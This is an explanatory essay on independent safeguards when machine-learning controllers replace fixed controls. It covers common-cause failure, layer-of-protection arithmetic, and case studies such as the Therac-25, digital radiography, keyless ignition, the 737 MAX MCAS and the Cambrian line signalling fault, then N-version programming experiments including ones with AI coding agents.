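# Which Independent Safeguards to Keep When Machine Learning Replaces Fixed Controls

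## What is an independent safeguard, and what changes when machine learning takes over?

An *independent safeguard* is a device, rule or check that can prevent harm even when the main controller, its sensors and its power have failed. Factories, hospitals, vehicles and payment systems contain such safeguards, and many date from a time when the main controller was a relay, a timer or a short program. When an organisation replaces that controller with one trained on data, it has to decide which of the old safeguards to keep, including some that are not on any list.

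Suppose a pump fills a fuel tank. A gauge measures the level, and a controller stops the pump when the gauge reads 90 percent. This is *deterministic control*, meaning that the same reading always gives the same response, by a rule that an engineer fixed in advance in software, wiring or mechanics. A float switch sits higher up the tank. If the fuel lifts the float, the switch cuts power to the pump motor, whatever the controller is doing. An operator walks past and looks at the tank every four hours. A low wall around the tank, called a bund, holds spilled fuel.

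A *demand* on the float switch is an occasion when it has to act to prevent harm, which happens whenever the level rises past 90 percent with the pump still running. The switch's *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD, is the chance that it does not work when needed. A *common-cause failure* is one event or shared weakness that disables several safeguards at once, such as a lightning strike that burns out both the gauge and the switch. On a larger site, a *safety instrumented system* does the float switch's job, using separate sensors, logic and valves or switches to bring the plant to a safe state when it crosses a limit.

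An *interlock* acts earlier, blocking an action unless a stated condition holds. It might keep the pump from starting while the tank's drain valve is open. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes interlocks from trips such as the float switch. A trip reacts to a level already out of bounds and should normally stay tripped until a person resets it. An interlock prevents the action that would cause the problem and resets itself. Both are *hard stops*, which block an action outright. A buzzer at 85 percent is a *soft alert*, which warns and can be overridden.

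The tank's small pump also protects against a spill, because it needs five hours to raise the level from the 90 percent mark to the rim. The operator comes by every four hours, so at least one visit always falls during that time. Nobody bought the pump for that reason. It is a *hidden safeguard*, a feature that prevents harm but isn't recorded as a safety feature. Replacing it with a bigger pump that took only two hours would remove the protection without anyone changing a recorded safety feature.

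### Four kinds of safeguard

Physical limits work by shape, strength or size. Examples are the bund, an overflow pipe, the small pump, and a relief valve that the pressure itself pushes open. They need no electricity, code or attention when danger arises, but they do need the right dimensions and some upkeep. For example, a leaking joint in a bund can go unnoticed until there is fuel in the bund.

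Separate automatic trips need a sensor that responds, logic that works and a switch or valve that moves. Whether they also need power depends on what they have to do. HSE distinguishes passive action, such as cutting power or isolating a vessel, from active action, such as injecting an inhibitor into a reaction or starting emergency cooling. The float switch is passive, and a power cut would stop the pump anyway. Emergency cooling needs power, but the event that makes it necessary may also have cut the power, so HSE counts the utilities as part of the protective system. Trips also need regular testing, because a seized float can go unnoticed until somebody lifts it.

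Fixed software limits are lines of code that cap an output or refuse a command, such as a rule that rejects any target level above 90 percent. They are cheap and fast, but they work only if the processor is running, the input is correct and nobody has altered the code. Many run on the same device as the controller they restrain, usually an industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). Most PLCs in service run their program in a repeating scan cycle, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026). Limits that share the controller's device stop working if its processor hangs, and they are lost if an engineer deletes the old program.

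A human check works only if the person is paying attention and has enough time, a visible sign of the problem and a way to stop the pump. Even in a well-designed system, HSE typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. It regards one in a hundred as the best achievable, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. But a person can investigate a smell of petrol where there is no instrument to measure it.

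### Three degrees of replacement

A *learned controller* is a control or decision system whose behaviour comes from training on data. It can advise, control under the old safeguards, or take over their function.

A system that advises might forecast deliveries and suggest how full to run the tank, leaving the operator or the old controller to act. Most industrial AI is still close to this. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* describes it as decision support or an addition to existing control logic, not yet the core of the system. Every old safeguard stays in place, but the operator may become a weaker one. The American and Australian cyber security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, in guidance written with several allied agencies, warn that operators who rely on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skill of running the plant by hand. A more cautious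 start is *shadow running*, in which the new system works on live inputs while its outputs have no effect.

In the next arrangement, the learned system sets the pump speed minute by minute, and the float switch and the bund remain. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025) describes a version for heavy machinery in which a neural network drives the machine in normal operation. When a supervisory layer detects unsafe behaviour, it disables the network and hands over to a back-up control policy, and the machine responds more sluggishly for the rest of that work cycle. This layer is a *safety monitor*, a separate system that watches the main controller and intervenes when it detects danger. A monitor's *coverage* is the share of the controller's dangerous errors that it catches in time.

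All the layers are still there, but the demand on them may have changed. A model whose training rewarded full use of the tank will hold the fuel nearer to the float than the old rule did, so the switch will have to act more often. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), classifies this as Usage Level C, which covers AI that is outside the safety function but can raise or lower the demand rate on it. The report also notes that if the limits around a learned controller are too simple, the controller ends up behaving like the limiter, which removes the reason for installing it.

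With absorption, the supplier shows that the model already predicts overfilling from flow, level and motor current, and the float switch is scrapped. Or the switch stays on the tank, but its wire now runs to the model as another input instead of to the motor. The loss is the same, though a visitor would not see it. Only absorption removes a layer of protection. A spill used to require the controller and the switch to fail on the same occasion, and now it requires only one failure. In the best-known precedent, which involved ordinary software rather than machine learning, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine relied on its program for checks that earlier models had made in hardware.

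Standards writers treat absorption as the hardest case. TR 5469 assigns Usage Level A1 to AI that can make automatic decisions inside a safety system. It notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. According to TR 5469, no known set of methods in 2024 reduced the risk enough for the technologies that are hardest to verify, which may include deep-learning models. A document that sets requirements is in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the project, lists AI within a safety function separately from non-AI safety functions around an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will supply the worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

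### What differs in a learned controller

A learned controller lacks the rule that somebody wrote down beforehand for the old one. It can still be predictable. TR 5469 points out that many trained models are deterministic once training ends, and a network with frozen weights gives the same pump speed for the same readings every time. Large language models are an exception, since their engineers usually build in randomness. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants.

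In the old program, an engineer can find the line that sets the 90 percent limit, read it, test it by itself and trace it back to the hazard of overfilling. TR 5469 explains that in a trained model, the written specification is replaced by the choice of training data and the loss function, which is the score that training tries to reduce. There is then no individual statement to check the behaviour against. Protections also stop being separable. A developer can add examples meant to teach the model not to overfill, but cannot be sure of their effect, and examples added later to address another risk may interfere with what the earlier ones achieved. The extent of these problems depends on the design. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a range from controllers that optimise over an explicit physical model to controllers that use no such model,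 and holds that the latter lack the interpretability and assurance that safety-critical systems need.

The logs of a well-protected tank contain almost no overfills, because the float switch and the operator prevented them. TR 5469 states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." A model trained on these logs therefore learns least about the states in which the safeguards mattered.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a related problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for systems that interpret sensor signals, gives the example of a road-scene model whose training categories did not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the model has no correct answer available, and neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. On the tank, the unfamiliar input could be as ordinary as a replacement gauge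 with a slightly different bias voltage. The old rule would go wrong too, but its error is easy to work out. If the new gauge reads five points low, the pump will stop at 95 percent instead of 90. With a neural network, someone has to test it to find out what it will do. Ferreira and colleagues also caution that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe, so detecting novelty is not the same as detecting error.

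A test result applies only to the version tested, and a retrained model is in effect a new controller. The example scheme in TR 5469 allows learning during operation only at Usage Level D, where the AI is separated enough that it cannot affect the safety function at all. At every other level, learning has to happen offline. Even if the model is frozen, its accuracy drifts as the plant changes.

A learned controller may well overfill the tank less often than the old rule did, and some tasks can't be done without one. Ferreira and colleagues observe that a plain laser sensor cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, so a car that stopped for everything the laser detected would be too cautious to use. Independent safeguards are needed because the learned controller will sometimes be wrong, and its errors are harder to list in advance than the old rule's were.

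### "Non-AI" is not the same as "independent"

A common response to these problems is to put a simple fixed rule around the learned system. Whether that adds an independent safeguard depends on what the rule is connected to. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an entry in the glossary of the American chemical engineers' institute, AIChE, defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario without being affected by the event that started it or by the action of any other layer. The definition does not depend on the technology used. At the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, three fixed alarms relied on the same gauge, and none of them sounded when it stuck, according to *Buncefield*, the account of the explosion by the British regulators in the COMAH Competent Authority.

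The same fault is easy to build into a learned system. A rule that stops the pump above 95 percent gives no independent protection if the level it checks is the model's own estimate. Ferreira and colleagues find that traditional safety monitors often rely on such estimates without checking them. TR 5469 permits a monitor that itself uses machine learning if the developer can justify the monitor's degree of independence from the main system.

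| | Separate sensor, power and cut-off | Shares a part with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Float switch that breaks the motor supply | Software limit that reads the controller's gauge |
| Learned | Camera model on its own computer and supply, trained on other data, with its own relay | Second network that checks the first network's level estimate |

A practical test is to freeze the controller, jam the gauge and cut the power, one at a time, and check whether the fuel stays in the tank each time. The float switch passes all three tests. A limit inside the controller fails when the controller freezes, and a separate computer that reads the controller's gauge fails when the gauge sticks. HSE's list of what systems can share also includes maintenance procedures and personnel, and people are easy to forget. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection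 Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, describe a site with level gauges that operators watched and a separately wired high-level alarm, both of which relied on a person to start a manual shutdown. They found that some of the seven risk studies they reviewed in detail handled such dependence inconsistently.

A safeguard that partly depends on another still has some value. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* distinguishes layers that share a component from separate layers that can fail from the same cause, and argues that giving a partly dependent layer full credit is too optimistic and giving it none is too pessimistic.

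### Why an idle safeguard looks useless

HSE's low-demand category covers safety systems that have to act no more than once a year, and many act far less often than that. If the tank's controller lets the level run past its limit once in twenty years on average, there is about a six in ten chance that a ten-year log will show no occasion when the float switch was needed. An analyst looking for components to cut would then find a maintenance bill and perhaps a few false trips that stopped deliveries, but no recorded benefit, because the benefit of a safeguard is a spill that did not happen.

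An empty log also has several possible causes. The controller may never have failed, the operator may have caught each failure before the fuel reached the float, or the switch may not work. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the switch at Buncefield had been left effectively inoperable after testing, and the staff did not know. HSE asks that protection systems indicate each demand and whether the necessary action followed. That would at least separate these cases for a trip, but a bund or a small pump keeps no log.

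The record counts the demands that the old controller made on the float switch. That controller is about to be replaced, so even a perfect record would not show how often the new one will place demands on the switch.

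## How have earlier upgrades lost safeguards that nobody had listed?

An idle safeguard looks useless, and the controller it guards can look safer than it is. In the 1980s a Canadian manufacturer took software from radiotherapy machines that had hardware interlocks and reused it in a new model that had fewer of them. The new model gave six patients massive overdoses. Hospital X-ray departments, carmakers, Boeing and a railway in Wales later lost protection in related ways. These five upgrades show how protection disappears when one technology replaces another, but none involved machine learning, so they are not evidence of how a learned controller behaves afterwards.

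### The Therac-25 and its reused software

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25 to treat shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron mode, according to *Medical Devices*, a later account of the same accidents. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the beam came on at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, a narrow, very intense electron beam reached the patient.

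AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. It was based on a machine that hospitals had used without any computer, and its computer only added convenience. With the Therac-25, AECL relied on the computer from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. Software checks replaced many of the interlocks that had confirmed the turntable's position.

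The safety purpose of these interlocks was obvious, and AECL deliberately gave some of them up. But nobody had recorded that the hardware also hid errors in the program. AECL reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager's knowledge. A safety analysis in March 1983 excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

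On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and, with the speed of long practice, pressed return through the rest of the screen. The program had already accepted the prescription as complete, so her correction reached the routine that positioned the turntable but not the routine that set the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations showed that the patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, may have received 16,500 to 25,000. The patient died five months after the treatment. In April the same malfunction occurred during the treatment of a second patient at the clinic, who died within three weeks.

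A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program kept a count in a single byte, which returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the turntable check whenever the count was zero. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April from complications of the overdose.

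A teaching clinic in Chicago provided the evidence that the older hardware had masked a software fault. Whenever a new class of students started using its Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the clinic's physicist, Frank Borger, found that certain ways of editing the prescription caused this. Leveson and Turner report that the cause was the same bug as in the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. Fuses had been blowing since the clinic acquired the machine, but nobody had recognized this as a sign that the protective circuits were needed.

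Borger's discovery shows that years of safe operation on the Therac-20 did not prove that the software was safe by itself. The discovery covers the fault behind the two Tyler accidents, but nobody can determine which errors caused the three earliest overdoses, so we can't claim that the Therac-20's hardware would have prevented all six.

AECL wrongly blamed a small switch on the turntable for an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. Its first repair was to modify that switch, and it announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns that December, hospital staff discounted the possibility of an overdose, partly because of that figure.

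The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded in 1987 that software alone could not ensure safe operation, and Leveson and Turner quote its demand for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's final plan included a separate circuit that shut the beam off after a single dangerous pulse, a sensor that let operators see the turntable's exact position, and an interlock that checked for the X-ray equipment before X-ray treatment. An outside consultant read the code for beam scanning and energy selection and found no path that led to an error, but the code was too complex for the inspection to support much confidence in it. AECL therefore added computer-independent interlocks for both functions.

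### X-ray film that turned black

Too much radiation turns X-ray film black, so a radiographer who set the exposure far too high could see the mistake as soon as the film was developed. The International Commission on Radiological Protection's *Managing Patient Dose in Digital Radiology* (2004) warned that digital detectors remove this sign, because they produce good images over a wide range of doses.

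Overexposure turned X-ray film black, which limited the dose because a picture taken far above the right exposure was useless. The blackening looked like a defect, since it spoiled the picture and could mean a repeat exposure, so a detector that never produced a black image seemed an obvious improvement. Digital processing adjusts brightness and contrast automatically, and extra radiation reduces the grain in the image. A radiographer who overexposes a patient therefore gets a slightly better picture, which creates an incentive to use more radiation than necessary.

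Vaño, Fernández and colleagues (2007), in *Transition from screen-film to digital radiography*, used a database of 204,660 patient doses to measure how doses changed when a Madrid hospital replaced film with digital detectors. The median dose at the patient's skin rose by between 40 and 103 percent, depending on the examination. The hospital corrected the increase within the first year. It then trained its radiographers and monitored doses through an online computer, and doses fell further, to between 15 and 38 percent of the European reference levels for film. This was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, so other changes may have contributed. But doses fell without a return to film, which suggests that the extra radiation had been unnecessary.

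No patient in that study had a visible injury, and the study did not follow patients to look for later disease. The harm was unnecessary exposure to radiation, which seldom prompts an investigation because no single patient can trace an illness to it.

The dose can also creep up over years. Gibson and Davidson, in *Exposure Creep in Computed Radiography*, followed two departments of one hospital from August 2007, both of which set exposures by hand. In intensive care, exposures rose significantly over 29 months and 17,678 images. In the emergency department, there was no significant trend across 69,327 examinations. Gibson and Davidson suspect that creep occurs where staff must judge the exposure for patients of very different sizes. From January 2010, the intensive care unit recorded the exposure reading from each chest X-ray in the patient's record so that the next radiographer could consult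 it, and the rise then stopped.

That reading, the exposure index, is the manufacturers' substitute for the black film. It indicates how much radiation reached the detector. It was a poor warning at first because each manufacturer devised its own scale. *From the use of exposure index in quality control testing* (2022) notes that a higher dose raised the number on some makers' equipment and lowered it on others'. A radiographer who moved between two rooms could mistake an overdose for an underdose. Manufacturers later came under pressure to agree on a single index.

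Film also revealed faults in the equipment. Many X-ray machines end the exposure automatically once enough radiation has reached the detector. If that device drifts out of calibration, film comes out too dark or too pale and somebody calls an engineer. *A survey of digital radiography practice in four South African teaching hospitals* (2010) points out that with a digital detector the fault can go unnoticed. So the upgrade weakened checks on both the radiographer and the machine, and neither check had been a separate device that anyone could see being removed.

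### The key in the ignition

A driver with a metal key normally had to switch the engine off before taking the key out, and had to take the key out to lock the car and go indoors. This habit protected anyone sleeping above an attached garage from carbon monoxide, because drivers who took their keys with them did not leave the engine running.

The American federal standard that covers car keys, number 114, exists to reduce crashes that result from theft and from parked cars rolling away, not to prevent exhaust poisoning. When manufacturers replaced the key with a radio fob and a start button, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) accepted that the "key" in the standard could be an electronic code. That code stays in the car's system until the driver switches off the engine, even if the fob is no longer in the car. A keyless car could therefore comply while letting its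 driver walk away with the engine running. Engines had also become quieter, which made the mistake harder to notice.

In May 2018 the *New York Times* reporters David Jeans and Majlie de Puy Kamp counted 28 people killed and 45 injured by carbon monoxide from keyless cars in the United States since 2006. No official body kept a complete record, so the true number may be higher. The count also doesn't measure how much danger keyless ignition added, because people had left cars with ordinary keys running in garages too. By 2018 keyless ignition was standard in more than half of new American cars, so estimating the added danger would require comparing death rates per car for the two designs.

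NHTSA had recognised the hazard by December 2011, when it proposed that keyless cars sound a loud alarm if the driver got out with the engine running. Carmakers objected, and the agency had still not issued a final rule by November 2021, when the infrastructure act gave it two years to write one requiring a device that automatically stops the engine after a set period of idling. Ford had already introduced an automatic shut-off with its 2013 models, and Toyota had announced one for its 2020 models.

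An alarm only alerts the driver, who may miss it if they are hard of hearing or already indoors. The timer stops the engine even if nobody notices it is running, as removing the key did, but only after the engine has run for a while.

### A pull on the control column

An electric motor can tilt the horizontal tail of a Boeing 737 to hold the nose up or down, an adjustment called trim. On earlier 737s, if the motor was driving the nose down and the pilot pulled back on the control column, switches connected to the column cut the motor off. Pilots naturally pull back when the plane's nose drops, so this reaction also stopped one possible cause of the drop.

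The 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. Boeing added MCAS, a program that followed a fixed rule to trim the nose down in that situation. MCAS had to operate while the pilot was pulling back on the control column, when the column switches would have stopped it, so Boeing disabled that cut-out whenever MCAS was active. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, described the change in its 2019 report on the first of the two crashes that followed.

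Pilots' manuals described the switches, but their loss during MCAS operation was much less visible. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual, and its safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted trim and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised that assumption in September 2019 because Boeing had not tested it against the warnings and alarms that the same sensor failure would set off in the cockpit.

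MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew trimmed it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. A similar failure on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed 157 in March 2019. Pulling the column did not stop the motor in either case. A separate pair of switches could still cut the motor's power, but someone had to diagnose the problem before using them. A crew had used them to save the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed.

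The old column cut-out switches would have stopped the motor for as long as the pilot kept pulling, which would have given the crew time. It is hard to say how much difference that alone would have made, because the crashes also depended on the single sensor, a program that could activate repeatedly and what the pilots had been told.

The Federal Aviation Administration let the MAX return to service in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot move the tail too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the column. Because of the last change, pilots can again counter MCAS by pulling on the column, and the pull no longer has to switch the motor off to work.

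### Speed limits that disappeared overnight

Railways temporarily lower the speed limit where, for example, people at a level crossing cannot see trains soon enough. On conventional British lines, drivers learn of these restrictions from a weekly notice, warning signs beside the track, and a sound in the cab set off by magnets between the rails.

In 2011, the Cambrian lines in Wales switched to a pilot version of a European signalling system that shows the permitted speed on a screen in the cab and automatically supervises the train's speed. The screen was supposed to include temporary speed restrictions, so the line no longer had trackside signs for them. Everyone knew the signs were there for safety, but it was less obvious that they had the advantage of staying in place when a computer restarted.

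*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigators, describes how a computer restart erased temporary speed limits for trains. Late on 19 October 2017, the computer that sends speed limits to trains reset itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. It kept only the permanent limits through a reset. A second system was meant to reload the temporary ones, but part of its program had failed and it sent nothing.

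The designers had known that the second system did not meet the required safety level, so they had added a human check. After each reset, signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before trains could run. That night the two matched, because the screen was still showing the restrictions from before the reset. The screen got its data through the same part of the program that had failed, so the check was not independent of the system it was meant to check.

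Four trains ran the next morning without the restrictions. The fourth approached a level crossing near Barmouth at about 80 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 30. Nobody was hurt. Its driver reported that the information on the screen was wrong. The drivers of the first three had reported nothing, although the rules still required them to know the restrictions and report any that were missing. RAIB observes that reliance on the screen may override what staff remember from the weekly notice. If so, the upgrade removed the signs and also made the drivers' memory a weaker safeguard.

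The same supplier, Ansaldo STS, had been building a related system for a high-speed line in eastern France. There, track maintenance staff working at a different site from the signallers would have had to verify the temporary restrictions after every reset. To avoid that inconvenience, the engineers moved the restrictions into memory that survives a reset, which happened to remove the weakness that later appeared in Wales. The Cambrian safety case relied on documents from the French project that predated the change, and the reviewers did not know about it. The supplier could still have altered the Welsh system, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen. The Welsh line went without the safeguard because no document described the French change as one.

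RAIB could not prove what made the program fail. The probable cause is a corrupted database, but staff deleted it and overwrote the logs while trying to get trains running again. The finding that one failure disabled both the reload and the check holds whatever the cause, because tests on a replica reproduced it.

At first, control centre staff re-entered every restriction by hand after a reset and sent out a test train. The centre later replaced these steps with a second reset, a check against a separate data logger and daily checks that trains were receiving the restrictions. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from the rail regulator, reports that a permanent repair came into use in May 2022. The system now keeps temporary restrictions in memory that survives a reset, as the French system does.

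The letter also records how another railway avoided the problem. High Speed 1, the line from London to the Channel Tunnel, has a panel of switches in each of its signalling rooms, which are about 14 kilometres apart. Staff can set a restriction by hand and padlock the switch, and the restriction is still in force after the signalling equipment loses power and restarts.

### Five kinds of hidden safeguard

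These losses fall into five kinds, and a single feature can belong to more than one. The column switches on the 737, for example, were both an inherited interlock and a safeguard that worked as a side effect of what pilots do anyway.

| Kind | Example | Why a list of safety features misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Masked fault | Therac-20 circuits that blocked the beam when the software went wrong | The list includes the circuit but not the error it is holding back |
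| Physical limit | Film that became useless above a certain dose | It looks like a shortcoming of the old equipment |
| Side effect of a human action | Taking out the key, which meant switching off the engine | People do it for another reason |
| Inherited interlock | Column switches carried over from earlier 737s | The new project treats it as a detail of the old design |
| Visible cue | A black film, or a speed sign beside the track | It counts as information, or as a nuisance |

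These cases illustrate physical limits less well than the other kinds of safeguard. Film comes closest, but it limited the dose only because the radiographer looked at it. The small fuel pump is a purer example of a physical limit.

Masked faults pose a different problem, because an organisation can list every interlock it owns and still not know which ones are regularly stopping faults. The Chicago clinic's blown fuses were evidence of such a fault, but nobody looked for the cause until two people had died in Texas.

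All five cases are well documented because something went wrong, or nearly did. The same is true of the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 and the trading loss at the broker Knight Capital in 2012. Cases chosen this way can't show how often removing an old feature is harmless. If a factory scrapped a redundant relay 20 years ago without any harm, there would be no accident report. Even among these cases, the loss did not always do damage. The emergency department that Gibson and Davidson studied had no black films to warn its staff either, but its exposures did not rise significantly.

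## How much protection does an independent safeguard add?

Accident reports can show that a lost safeguard mattered, but rarely how much. Process engineers estimate the amount with *layer of protection analysis*, or LOPA. They multiply the frequency of a starting fault by the PFD of each independent layer that could stop the fault from becoming an accident. The method is more than 30 years old and came into general use after a textbook appeared in 2001, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), in which two of the method's originators explain how not to use it.

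Suppose the controller on the fuel tank fails to stop the pump once in ten years on average. A buzzer then sounds, but one time in ten the operator doesn't respond in time. The float switch, which is the separate trip, fails one time in 100. The small pump fills the tank so slowly that, even if nobody intervened, only one fault in ten could cause an overflow before the delivery ended. These figures are invented, except the one for the operator, which is HSE's usual assumption.

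| Tank | Calculation | Overflows per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers in place | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | |
| Trip removed | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times worse |
| Trip removed and bigger pump fitted | 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 times worse |

The pump is not a protective device, so strictly speaking it has no PFD. LOPA can include helpful circumstances like this one as extra multipliers, but only if the analyst notices them. An analyst who overlooked the pump would overestimate the risk today, and would see no change in the calculated risk if somebody fitted a bigger pump.

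Engineers can also start from a target frequency and work backwards to the PFD that a safety instrumented system must achieve, as Chambers (2020) describes in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. If the tank's owner will accept one overflow in 100,000 years, the trip needs a PFD of 0.01 after accounting for the other layers. With the bigger pump it would need 0.001, so buying that pump would have made the existing trip inadequate.

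The multiplication is valid only if each layer's chance of failing stays the same after the fault has happened and the other layers have failed. If the starting fault is a stuck gauge and the buzzer gets its signal from that gauge, the operator hears nothing, so the operator's factor is 1 instead of 0.1. If half the tank's faults were stuck gauges, the estimate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 18,000.

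The table also leaves out the operator's walk past the tank every four hours. An operator too busy to answer the buzzer may also be too busy to make the round, so the two checks are hard to count separately. HSE's laboratory finds it problematic to demonstrate that an operator's tasks are independent, and considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems (HSL, 2016).

### What 5 percent of shared failures does

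Suppose the owner adds a second float switch and each switch has a PFD of 0.01. Multiplying gives a 0.0001 chance that both fail. But 5 percent of each switch's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a technician who sets both floats too high or fuel residue that gums them up.

Shared causes disable both switches on 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands. The other failures coincide on 0.0095 × 0.0095 of demands, or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.0006, six times the figure from simple multiplication. A third switch of the same type would remove almost all of the 0.00009 but none of the 0.0005, because the same residue would gum it up too. Once shared causes account for most double failures, the owner gains more by making the second safeguard different from the first than by adding copies.

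### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Two safeguards can also fail together even if they share no parts. In *N-version programming*, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Its supporters expected different teams to make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million simulated inputs and compared the results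 with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. They actually failed together on 1,255. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

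More than one programmer made the same mistake when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, then from any one of the points the other two are either in the same direction or in opposite directions, and these programmers forgot the second case. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

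Two programs can fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes earlier mathematical models of this effect. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each of two programs independently fails on half of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each program then has a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, and if their failures were independent across all demands, both would fail with probability 0.000025. But both fail on a quarter of the hard demands, which is 0.0025 of all demands, or 100 times more. The first program fails only on hard demands, so when it fails, the second has a 0.5 probability of failing too, compared with its average of 0.005.

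The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much variety. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and said that their own experiments had produced different results.

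In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 that their programs had failed less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The later UCLA study that the critics relied on had counted identical faults but had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are unrelated. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had meanwhile examined 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

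The critics were right that students had written short programs for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to that problem from the start. They never claimed that a second or third program was useless. In their data, a single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting greatly reduced failures, but by much less than a designer would have predicted by multiplying the programs' individual failure rates.

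*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, 27 never failed in a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical error: they used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which the specification asked for. Programs written by different companies' agents and in different programming languages shared this error. Voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131.

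Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among the programs gave less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only about a quarter when the same model wrote all the versions. The programs' failures coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, than on ordinary ones, and shared failures do the most damage there. Most of these models were small or already dated, and newer ones make fewer errors, but the errors that remain can still coincide. Neither study tested a learned controller, but the results are a reason for caution when an organisation has one model write both a control program and the check on it.

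### A backup simple enough to be perfect

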